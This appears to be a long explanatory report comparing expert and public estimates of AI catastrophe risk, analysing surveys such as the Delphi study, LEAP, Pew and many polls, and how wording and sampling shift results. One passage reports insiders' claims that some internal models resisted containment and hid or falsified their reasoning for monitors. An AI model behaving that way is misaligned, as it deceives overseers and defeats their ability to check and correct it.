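| Use of AI for weapons, cyberattacks or mass harm | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power and unfair sharing of benefits | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition that leads developers to release unsafe systems | 16.6% | 7% |
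| False or misleading information | 12.8% | 5–10% |

Environmental harm (12 percent) and inequality and unemployment (11 percent) also stayed above 10 percent with mitigations, and none of the 24 risks fell below 5 percent. Saeri and colleagues deliberately did not specify the mitigations, so each expert imagined different ones. The risks with the highest initial estimates also fell the most. The second column is therefore better evidence that experts think action would help than of what any particular law would achieve.

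Saeri and colleagues warn against adding the risks together, because the risks overlap and their outcomes are probably correlated. For instance, an AI system that helps a terrorist design a virus could count under both of the first two headings in the table. If 18 separate catastrophes each had a 10 percent chance and were independent, the chance of at least one by 2030 would be about 85 percent. Nobody asked the experts to estimate the chance of at least one catastrophe.

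The study also shows that experts' concern can differ from their estimates of harm, as it did for the lay people who rated nuclear power in Oregon. Excessive reliance on AI ranked eighth out of 24 risks when experts chose the three that concerned them most, but 20th by severity. This may be partly because all the experts voted on concern, whereas only those with relevant knowledge rated severity.

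### Safety specialists and laboratory employees

The figure of 25 percent comes from the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leading figures in existential risk work. In February 2026 the organisers asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, the median was 25 percent, the mean was 34 percent, and the range was 5 to 95 percent. The question did not name AI as the cause, and one respondent had nuclear war in mind. Another put extinction below 10 percent but thought permanent disempowerment considerably more likely. Some said disempowerment need not be a catastrophe if human values survived it.

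The organisers acknowledge that people who have devoted their careers to existential risk have usually already concluded that it is serious. Their median estimate therefore cannot represent expert opinion in general. This does not make them wrong, just as a cardiologist's choice of career does not discredit what she says about heart disease.

Other researchers may be less worried because they know less about the arguments. Field (2025) tested this idea on 111 experts, most of them academics, in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (P(doom) is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Seventy-seven percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least about a fifth agreed with both.

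Field also asked the experts how well they knew several concepts from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. About 63 percent had never heard of it or knew only the name. Those who knew it better were less likely to call the risks overstated. Another was scalable oversight, which means keeping control of systems more capable than the people supervising them. Of those familiar with it, 15 percent agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41 percent of the others.

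Field describes the link between familiarity and concern as strong, but the correlation for instrumental convergence was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in opinion. It is also uncertain whether familiarity causes concern, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Safety researchers, who are both familiar and concerned, made up 9 percent of the sample, and most of them came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

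Field tested whether reading a short text would change participants' minds. Each participant read one of four texts, three warnings about technology and an ordinary news story about AI, and then rated the same statements again. Their opinions hardly changed. This gives little support to the idea that sceptics would worry more if they read more, although one short passage is a weak test and only 87 people continued past it.

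Employees of the leading AI companies work with unreleased models, so they have information that outsiders cannot get. Mills, a reporter for the news site Axios, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI for an article published on 24 November 2026. According to these sources, many employees no longer believe that the companies can safely release their strongest internal models. The sources said staff found some models difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests, and that these models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false account of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could solve these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

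OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic answered that keeping a model inside the company does not make the model safe. It also said that it may slow down or hold back even when doing so is costly.

The article is good evidence that some people with direct knowledge are seriously alarmed, but weak evidence of how common that alarm is. It is not a survey, so "many" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of them. Alarmed employees have more reason than contented ones to talk to a reporter, though employees who own shares in their company have a financial reason to keep quiet.

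### What moves the numbers

Self-selection can have a very large effect on survey results. In an extreme example, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the audience at a Harvard event with the researchers AI Impacts surveyed on nearly the same question. Before the event, the audience's mean answer was 50.5 percent, compared with 16.2 percent for the researchers, and its median was between 40 and 60 percent, compared with 5 percent. People who attend an event about AI and extinction tend to take the idea seriously already. But the audience also answered more than two years later, chose from ranges instead of writing a number, and saw slightly different wording, so self-selection does not account for the whole gap.

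A low response rate biases a survey only if the people who reply hold different views from those who don't. In a hypothetical field of 1,000 researchers, 200 worried researchers would answer 20 percent and the other 800 would answer 2 percent. If everyone replied, the median would be 2 percent and the mean 5.6 percent. If 40 percent of the worried researchers replied but only 8 percent of the others did, the survey would receive 80 answers from the first group and 64 from the second, an overall response rate of about 14 percent. The median would then be 20 percent and the mean 12 percent. The same overall response rate would not cause this bias if both groups were equally likely to reply.

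With a response rate of 15 percent, the AI Impacts results could therefore be seriously distorted, but the vague invitation and the answers of people new to the subject suggest that any distortion was small. A later survey by researchers at University College London had a response rate of 4 percent. The Delphi team could calculate a rate only for people nominated by the team or by their own colleagues, 20 percent of whom took part. The team also recruited through professional networks and a public self-nomination form, and it accepts that such volunteers may be more worried than other experts.

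The time horizon matters because a risk has more chances to occur in a century than in a decade. A 5 percent risk spread evenly over 100 years comes to about 0.5 percent in any ten years. McGreevy (2026), in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, reports one researcher's estimate for the next decade alone. On this arithmetic, that estimate is about 20 times as high as AI Impacts' median, although the stated percentage is only about double. It also covers only the death of everyone, not the loss of control.

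Spreading the risk evenly over the years is a poor assumption for AI, though, if the danger depends on when very capable systems arrive. The median attendee at the 2026 summit saw a 50 percent chance that, by 2033, AI could automate more than 90 percent of the jobs in the 2025 economy. For someone with that view, most of the risk before 2100 may lie in the next two decades. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey gave almost the same answers whether or not the question set a 100-year deadline, so either they expected any catastrophe to happen within 100 years or they paid little attention to the deadline.

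The definition of harm probably explains much of the difference between the Delphi results and other forecasts. In the Delphi study, an AI-related loss of $100 billion would count as a catastrophe. Hurricane Katrina did more damage than that in 2005. Saeri and colleagues first set the threshold at $10 billion but raised it after a pilot because some of the risks already cause more than that in losses each year. They contrast their figures with forecasting tournaments in which participants put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01 and 0.35 percent. In one of those tournaments, a catastrophe meant about 800 million deaths.

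Secondhand reports of the numbers also tend to obscure the definitions behind them. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* opens with a one-in-five chance of harm that "could kill millions" and mentions only further down that financial losses would count too.

The table below collects the main answers. The Delphi figures are means, so they are better compared with AI Impacts' mean than with its median.

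| Group | Question | Date | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | Chance that AI advances cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, no deadline | October 2023 | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| The same researchers | Chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | October 2023 | Median 5%, mean 9% |
| AI risk experts (Saeri and colleagues) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 from AI with dangerous capabilities | September–November 2025 | Mean 21.5%, or 12% with mitigations |
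| Leading figures in AI safety and existential risk | Chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | February 2026 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| AI experts, mostly academics (Field) | Should technical AI researchers be concerned about catastrophic risks? | Published 2025 | 77% agree |
| The same experts | Are catastrophic risks from advanced AI generally overstated? | Published 2025 | 43% agree |
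| Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI (Mills) | Can the companies safely release their strongest internal models? | November 2026 | "Many" doubt it; no percentage |

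## What the public says about AI risk

Public answers about AI risk vary as widely as expert ones. In 2026, 73 percent of American adults told one pollster they were concerned about AI as a threat to human survival. In another poll, 27 percent of registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. When Gallup asked an open question about the country's most important problem, about 1 percent named advancing technology. These figures are compatible because the first measures concern, the second perceived probability, and the third salience.

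### Concern

The 73 percent comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September after public warnings about rogue AI agents. The pollsters asked how concerned people were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Thirty-eight percent were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned. Fourteen percent were not so concerned and 11 percent not concerned at all.

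This is good evidence that the worry is widespread. Quinnipiac calls randomly generated telephone numbers, so its respondents had not signed up to give their opinions, and 73 percent is too large a majority for ordinary sampling error to explain. But those respondents do not necessarily expect a catastrophe. Someone who puts the chance at 1 percent can still be very concerned, given what is at stake. The question also specifies no time frame, and its phrase "could potentially" covers even unlikely outcomes. Without experts' answers to the same question, the figure cannot show that public concern is amplified.

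When Quinnipiac asked respondents which worried them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents. Some of the 73 percent who were worried about human survival were therefore presumably thinking of a terrorist or a government with a new weapon rather than AI escaping human control.

In another poll that autumn, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, though they were optimistic about AI's contribution to science, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports an October poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago. In that poll, 64 percent said AI was moving too fast, 27 percent considered the pace about right and 8 percent considered it too slow. Earlier in the year,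 the "too fast" share was 59 percent in a Fox News poll, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and 71 percent in a May Economist/YouGov poll, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). The three figures therefore do not show a steady rise.

Democrats tend to be more worried than Republicans, but the size of the gap depends on the question. In the AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) shows a similar gap, with 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans calling the risks of AI very serious. The gap was smaller when the Pew Research Center asked in June whether the growing use of AI in daily life made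 people more concerned or more excited. In that poll, 56 percent of Democrats and 49 percent of Republicans were more concerned. President Trump opposes slowing AI down, which may make the pace of development more partisan than AI in daily life.

The partisan difference is also fairly new. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45 to 44 percent.

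### Trust in AI companies

In the same Quinnipiac University Poll, 74 percent of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45 percent who had none at all. Only 3 percent trusted them a lot. In a Gallup and Bentley University survey reported by Semafor, 27 percent of adults trusted businesses in general to use AI responsibly. People seem to trust the technology slightly more than the executives. In February 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 58 percent had little or no trust in AI.

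Such distrust is one of the conditions that make amplification more likely. People may think an executive is highly competent and still expect him to put profit before safety, so they would probably be quick to blame AI companies after an accident.

The distrust does not seem to make people dismiss the companies' warnings. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes a Politico poll of 2,064 adults that Public First conducted online on 13–15 September. About half thought that AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe it, and 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing. Since only 24 percent of adults in the Quinnipiac poll had some or a lot of trust in those leaders, many people must distrust them in general but think they are sincere about this. That is reasonable, since a company does not obviously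 gain by calling its own product deadly. People who think the warnings are sincere may still think they are wrong.

### Perceived probability

Most pollsters ask the public to describe the risk of an AI catastrophe in set words rather than give a percentage. A "moderate" risk might mean 5 percent to one respondent and 40 percent to another. In the Politico poll, 17 percent considered it "almost certain" that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, adds that 22 percent saw a very small risk or none. The first three groups add up to 63 percent, but the largest of them chose "moderate", so the "terrified" in the title is an exaggeration.

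The share of Americans who are "almost certain" that AI will destroy humanity may also be lower than Public First's 17 percent if its poll used a panel that anyone can join. Online polls often use such panels, and some members click through without reading. Their careless answers distort estimates of rare opinions the most. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) gives an extreme example from a different subject. In one open-panel poll, 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but when Pew put the question to a randomly recruited panel, the figure was 3 percent.

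A 2023 survey asked Americans for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The estimated mean was 26 percent, the median was 15 percent, and the most common answer was about 1 percent. As with the AI researchers, a minority of very high answers raised the mean.

Even the median may overstate what people believe. When the same team had earlier offered a verbal scale, an estimated 66 percent of Americans chose "not at all likely". Only about a third chose anything stronger, yet half gave 15 percent or more when they had to write a number. Other differences between the questionnaires may explain part of this gap, but it seems that a fair number of people will call an event "not at all likely" and also give it a probability of about 15 percent.

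An older survey asked 395 people for the chance that humans would die out from any cause:

| Period | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Next 50 years | 1% | 8% |
| Next 100 years | 5% | 16% |
| Next 500 years | 20% | 29% |

So the earlier survey's median for all causes combined over a century was a third of the later survey's median for AI alone by 2100. Opinion may have changed between the two surveys, but AI Impacts found the same oddity among researchers. All these percentages predate the events of 2026, so they are a weak guide to what the public would say now.

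### How wording changes the answer

Survey results on AI and human extinction range from about a quarter of respondents to almost three-quarters, depending on the question, though the questions can sound the same in a headline.

| Poll | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
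| Politico, September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that advanced AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
| Yahoo News and YouGov, October 2025 | Somewhat or very likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% |
| YouGov, March 2026 | Concerned that "a technology" will cause the end of the human race | 41% |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |

More people say they are concerned about an outcome than say it is likely. But the Yahoo News poll (described in SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction*, 2026) and the poll by the online magazine The Argument both asked about likelihood, and their results still differ by 26 points. One sampled all adults and the other only registered voters. Respondents may also read "destroy humanity" as something short of everyone's death, such as the collapse of civilisation.

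Naming AI in the question probably matters too. When YouGov asked in March 2026 about "a technology" ending the human race, 41 percent were concerned, 45 percent were not, and 14 percent took neither side. When Quinnipiac named AI, only 2 percent took neither side. But the difference could also come from six months of news between the polls, or from people being less willing to say "I don't know" to a telephone interviewer than to tick it on a screen. In 2023, naming AI seems to have made little difference. When YouGov asked that year about the end of the human race, before mentioning any cause, 43 percent of Americans were concerned, almost the same as the shares of liberals and conservatives who were concerned about AI causing it.

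None of these comparisons is an experiment, since nobody assigned the wordings at random. A cleaner comparison comes from a survey of 2,519 people that researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) conducted in October 2025. In that survey, 48.6 percent said AI was very or extremely risky for society, but only 34.7 percent said it was that risky for the average American.

The gap is wider when people consider their own lives. In 2026, 79 percent of Americans told Gallup (2026) that AI would reduce the number of jobs in the country over the next ten years. But Saad (2026) reports that 27 percent of workers worried that technology could make their own job obsolete, up seven points in a year. Most workers evidently expect the losses to affect other people. Both views can be correct, because the labour market can lose millions of jobs while most people keep theirs.

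Offering a middle answer also changes poll results. Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives, and did not offer "about equal" as an answer. Four other polls offered a middle answer. For one of them, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March. The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI* reports its results. The other three were by the Pew Research Center (2026), Gallup and Bentley University, and the polling firm Ipsos (*Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*).

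| Poll in 2026 | Subject | Negative | In between | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September | Harm or good in day-to-day life | 53% | Not offered | 34% |
| Gallup and Bentley, May | Harm or good | Nearly 40% | About half | 9% |
| Pew, June | Concern or excitement about AI in daily life | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Annenberg, February–March | Effect on the United States over ten years | 42% | 32% | 17% |
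| Ipsos | Effect on society today | 35% | A majority | 10% |

Quinnipiac and Gallup asked nearly the same question, so their polls are the best ones to compare. In the poll that offered a middle answer, the negative share was about 14 points lower and the positive share 25 points lower. From that result, a journalist could accurately report that the public looks less hostile, because fewer than half take the negative side, or that it looks more lopsided, because critics outnumber enthusiasts by more than four to one instead of about three to two.

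Answers about policy also depend on the options offered. When Politico gave people two choices, 48 percent chose to pause AI development and 31 percent chose to continue it. When Quinnipiac gave four, 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. Many people who back a pause when there are only two choices would probably accept a slowdown.

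Despite this variation, more people were negative about AI than positive in all five American polls that Roser compared for Our World in Data, a research site based in Oxford. The comparison included only polls that had recruited their respondents at random. Strong feelings were also mostly negative. In an October poll by Ipsos, 17 percent called AI extremely bad for society and 2 percent called it extremely good.

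The polls are less consistent on whether opinion is getting worse. In Pew's surveys, the share of people who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023, and was 52 percent again in June 2026. In the Gallup and Bentley survey, the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31 to nearly 40 percent in one year. Pew's question may not capture such a change because people who were already more concerned than excited in 2023 cannot report that their concern has grown.

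### Differences between countries

American opinion is a poor guide to opinion elsewhere. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports a Gallup study in which positive feelings about AI were more common than negative ones in 34 of 37 countries. In its 32-country survey, *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, Ipsos found more excitement in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in Europe and North America. In *What does the public think about AI?*, a review of earlier surveys, the British research institute GovAI also warns against generalising from one region to another.

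Experience with the technology does not seem to calm people. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) describes what Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West", in which people tend to be more fearful about the future in wealthy countries where many use AI every day. Wealthy countries differ from poorer ones in many other ways, so this does not prove that using AI causes worry. But use and worry do coexist. In the Yahoo News poll in which 53 percent thought AI likely to destroy humanity, 85 percent of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. Enjoyment helped to attenuate the perceived risk of smoking, but it does not appear to have done the same for AI, at least in what users tell pollsters.

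### Salience

Few people mention AI when pollsters let them choose the subject. Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the most important problem facing the country, without giving them a list. In Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, the category "advancement of computers/technology" stood at less than half a percent from May to July 2026 and at 1 percent from August to October. By comparison, 26 percent named the government and 17 percent the cost of living.

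The category is broader than AI, but it may also miss some worries about AI. Someone who answers "jobs" because she expects a machine to take hers is probably counted under unemployment. Even so, far more people express concern when a question asks about AI directly. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. People can sincerely hold that view and still not think of AI when asked to name the country's problems.

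*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters conducted in May and June. Twenty-seven percent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6 percent placed AI among their top two issues. Of all respondents, 25 percent thought extinction likely but did not place AI in their top two.

Voters who thought AI would probably end the human race were hardly more likely than other voters to treat it as a political priority. About 2 percent of all voters both expected extinction and ranked AI in their top two, which is roughly 7 percent of those who expected extinction. Among other voters, the share who ranked AI that high, found by subtraction, was 5 or 6 percent.

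An issue can be third on a voter's list and still matter to her, so "don't care" is too strong. But the result makes it hard to take every answer of "likely" at face value. Some respondents may have agreed with an alarming statement without considering its implications. Others may think extinction is likely but distant, or that no politician can prevent it.

Jain's explanation is that the danger remains theoretical until people see its effects in their lives. He compares it with abortion, where polls did not show how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would damage Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it in 2022. His poll contains a hint of the same pattern, since voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two already most exposed to AI. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that it would take a crisis to make AI a priority.

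AI also ranks low among public concerns outside the United States. Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026), which covers 107 countries and areas, found that people's main concerns were the economy, work, governance and safety. AI could affect all four, but people who lose a job or a sense of security because of AI may not make the connection, and would then report a different concern to pollsters.

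## Public and expert answers to the same questions

Few studies have asked the public and experts identically worded questions about AI, and in the answers neither group is consistently more pessimistic. In 2024, Americans were more than three times as likely as AI experts to say they were more concerned than excited about AI. But in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts' estimate of the probability of a deadly or very costly AI incident by 2050 was nearly twice the public's.

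### Two ways to measure the gap

The 2050 forecast comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members answer a survey about AI roughly once a month. They include AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who forecast unusually accurately in past tournaments and need not be experts on AI. In Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the institute asked how likely an AI-driven event was to kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median answer was 62 percent among experts, 70 percent among superforecasters and 35 percent among the public.

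The simplest way to express the gap is to subtract one figure from the other:

*gap in points = public figure − expert figure*

Here the gap is 35 − 62, or −27 points, and the minus sign indicates attenuation. But for rare events, subtraction makes large relative differences look small. If the public gave an event a 1 percent chance and experts gave it 0.1 percent, the gap would be less than one point, although the public would think the event ten times as likely. A ratio of odds avoids this problem. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a probability of 35 percent means odds of 35 to 65, or 0.54.

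*odds ratio = [public ÷ (100 − public)] ÷ [experts ÷ (100 − experts)]*

For Wave 9, the ratio of the public's odds to the experts' was 0.54 ÷ 1.63, or 0.33. The public's odds were a little under a quarter of the superforecasters'. For questions about harm, a ratio below 1 indicates attenuation and a ratio above 1 indicates amplification.

Both formulas also work for the share of people who chose a particular answer. A gap of 27 points between two shares means only that more people in one group chose that answer, perhaps with no more conviction than anyone else, whereas the same gap between two probabilities means that a typical expert thinks the event is more likely than a typical member of the public does.

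The event in the Wave 9 question is not extreme. A single airliner crash could kill more than 50 people, and the question covers any such accident caused by AI anywhere in the world over about 24 years. Experts and superforecasters most often expected the cause to be errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or cyberattacks, followed by military systems. Both groups gave even odds that such an accident, if it happened at all, would happen by 2035. For the median expert, that implies about a 31 percent chance of one by that year.

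### Who is on the panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts completed at least one survey in the first three waves: 119 policy specialists, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. About 7 percent of the experts on the institute's lists took part. People with ties to effective altruism made up 14 percent of those invited and 28 percent of those who answered. Reducing their weight to match their share of invitations did not meaningfully change the results.

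The public sample of 1,400 people is more of a problem. Most had taken part in the institute's earlier studies on CloudResearch Connect, a website that pays people to answer surveys, and the institute chose those who had been highly engaged in projects lasting several weeks. It then weighted their answers to match the US population by age, gender, race, income, education and party. This weighting cannot correct for other differences between people who enjoy long forecasting exercises and people who would never start one.

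The public respondents took the task seriously. The median member of the public spent 29 minutes on each survey, whereas Pew designs its surveys to take 10 to 15. Murphy and colleagues also checked whether low effort could explain why the public's answers differed from the experts'. They compared members of the public who had forecast accurately in other studies with those who had not, and neither group systematically expected more AI progress than the other.

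The public's lower figure for a harmful event may result from lower expectations of AI. In the 2025 waves, the median expert predicted that AI would assist with 18 percent of American working hours by 2030, while the median member of the public predicted 10 percent. Experts gave a 32 percent chance that AI would prove at least as important as the printing press or the Industrial Revolution, and the public gave 22 percent. Someone who doubts that companies will soon let AI run a power grid has little reason to expect AI to cause a grid failure. Public concern would then be attenuated even if people neither trusted AI companies nor believed the technology was safe. The experts may also be better at forecasting. In an earlier tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found that experts and superforecasters substantially outperformed educated members of the public on near-term questions,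 though both underestimated AI progress.

### The larger catastrophe

Wave 9 also included a question about a far worse event, in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10 percent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period. That would be more than 800 million people today. The institute asked for separate forecasts for a world in which AI progresses slowly up to 2030, so that it remains a capable assistant, and one in which it progresses rapidly enough to match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave these probabilities:

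| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The experts' estimate for 2050 is 62 percent for an event that kills 50 people, but 5 percent or less for one that kills hundreds of millions, even if AI advances fast. If progress is rapid, the median expert attributes about two-thirds of the total risk of a catastrophe that large to AI.

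The institute also put this question to the public, but its summary gives no public figure. The public's estimate may not be lower than the experts' this time. In the 2023 survey of Americans, the median chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 was 15 percent, higher than the 10 percent that LEAP's median expert gives to a less complete disaster in the rapid-progress scenario. The two surveys differ in date, wording and sample, so the comparison is only weak evidence. If it holds, the public attenuates the risk of a moderate AI disaster and amplifies the risk of an extreme one, because its estimates fall much less steeply as the harm gets worse.

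### Pew's comparison of the public with AI experts

The largest set of matched questions for the United States comes from Pew's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025). Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October. It recruits its public panel by choosing home addresses at random, which gives nearly every adult a chance of selection. It drew the experts from people who had written papers for, or spoken at, 21 AI conferences in 2023 or 2024, on subjects including policy, ethics and social science as well as engineering. Because the true make-up of the profession is unknown, Pew did not weight the experts' answers, which represent only the people who replied.

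The experts felt much more positive about AI than the public did. Fifty-one percent of the public and 15 percent of the experts were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. Three-quarters of the experts expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with a quarter of the public. Fifty-six percent of the experts and 17 percent of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, a gap of 39 points.

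Some of the gap between experts and the public depends on which experts replied. Of the experts, 63 percent of men and 36 percent of women expected a positive effect on the country. Those figures imply that about a quarter of the experts were women. If half had been women, the experts' overall figure would have been about 50 percent, and the gap with the public about 33 points. Answers differed less by employer, with 63 percent of experts in private companies and 55 percent of those in universities expecting a positive effect.

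Some of the widest gaps between the public and experts were about work. Among the public, 64 percent thought AI would lead to fewer jobs over 20 years, compared with 39 percent of experts, and 56 percent were very or extremely concerned about job losses, compared with 25 percent of experts. But when Pew Research Center also asked about particular occupations, the public was not consistently more pessimistic. In each group, 73 percent expected fewer jobs for cashiers, and the groups differed by one point on journalists. Experts were more pessimistic about lawyers (38 percent against 23) and truck drivers (62 percent against 33), while the public was more pessimistic about teachers.

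The public was more worried than experts about jobs in general, but less likely to expect job losses among truck drivers. This difference matters because there are millions of truck drivers. Experts were familiar with the progress of self-driving vehicles in 2024, while many members of the public may not have been; 21 percent said they were unsure.

The public and experts hardly differed on several familiar harms. Two-thirds of the public and 70 percent of experts were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, and 55 percent of each group were highly concerned about biased decisions. Experts were a little more pessimistic about elections, which 61 percent of them and 50 percent of the public expected AI to harm.

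The public and experts also largely agreed about regulation. About six in ten adults and 56 percent of experts were more worried that the US government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far. Majorities of both groups had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Among the experts, 60 percent of those at universities lacked confidence, compared with 39 percent of those at companies. The public's wish for regulation is hard to dismiss as ignorance, because most of the experts in Pew's survey shared it.

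### Why the optimism gap varies from 39 points to 15

LEAP's Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, included a question very similar to Pew's about AI's overall impact on the United States over 20 years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 57.5 percent of experts and 42 percent of the public expected a positive impact. This 15.5-point gap is well under half the size of Pew's.

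The experts' answers are almost identical in the two surveys, even though Pew surveyed conference authors and LEAP includes economists and policy researchers. The surveys differ almost entirely in the public's answers, which were 17 percent positive in one and 42 percent positive in the other.

Americans have not become much more optimistic since then. In Annenberg's early 2026 poll, 17 percent were positive about the next ten years. Ropek's *Pew study* reports a figure of 16 percent from a more recent Pew survey, which asked about the next 20 years.

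Answer options could matter more. Pew let people say that the effects would be equally positive and negative, or that they were not sure, and 49 percent of the public and 29 percent of the experts chose one of those answers. If Pew had made everyone take a side and those respondents had split evenly, the public's positive share would have risen to about 42 percent, the same as in Wave 8, but the experts' share would have risen to about 70 percent, compared with 57.5 percent in Wave 8. If they had instead divided in the same proportions as everyone else, the gap would have grown to 46 points. A lack of such options in Wave 8 therefore cannot explain its smaller gap unless LEAP's experts are also more pessimistic than Pew's. Wave 8 also evidently offered a middle answer on at least one question, since 37 percent of the public thought AI would make people better at difficult decisions and 39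 percent thought it would make them worse, which leaves about a quarter who chose neither.

The most likely remaining explanation is the difference between the samples. Pew's respondents are close to a cross-section of the country, whereas LEAP's volunteered for weeks of online forecasting and had been thinking about AI for months by Wave 8. They are probably more comfortable with technology than other people with the same demographics. The gap Pew found is therefore the better estimate for Americans in general.

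The same doubt applies to the 35 percent in Wave 9, since it comes from the same panel. If LEAP's public participants are unusually favourable to AI, they may also give lower probabilities of harm than a random sample would, and a random sample might come closer to the experts' 62 percent. Correcting for this bias would have to triple the public's odds to close the gap completely.

Wave 8 also contains the best evidence on how fast each group expects AI to advance. The institute used measurements from METR, a group that tests AI systems, and asked when a model would complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, with 80 percent success. The median superforecaster answered 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. The three groups' forecasts of the task length models would reach by the end of 2026 were much closer, between 3 and 3.5 hours.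 On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, already above the public's forecast for December.

Another question used the Technological Richter Scale, which the American statistician Nate Silver devised to rank inventions by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the experts who answered in both periods raised their average forecast for AI in 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06, while the public's moved only from 7.18 to 7.25. The public is more negative about AI than experts are and also expects it to change society less. These attitudes are compatible, but the first would tend to raise a person's estimate of the chance of a disaster and the second would tend to lower it.

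The experts were optimistic except about relationships. Sixty-eight percent of experts and 67 percent of the public thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, compared with 51 percent of superforecasters.

### Similar harms, fewer benefits

British evidence suggests that the public and AI researchers disagree much more about AI's benefits than about its harms. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed researchers around the world in June and July 2024 and analysed 4,260 replies in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). They copied several questions from surveys of the British public, mainly a 2023 survey by the Office for National Statistics.

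When asked how AI could harm people's lives, researchers and the public chose the same top three answers: disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service, and the researchers' was less social contact. They disagreed about the benefits. Thirty-six percent of the British public said they did not think AI could have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with fewer than 1 percent of researchers. Twenty-eight percent of the public and 9 percent of researchers thought the risks outweighed the benefits.

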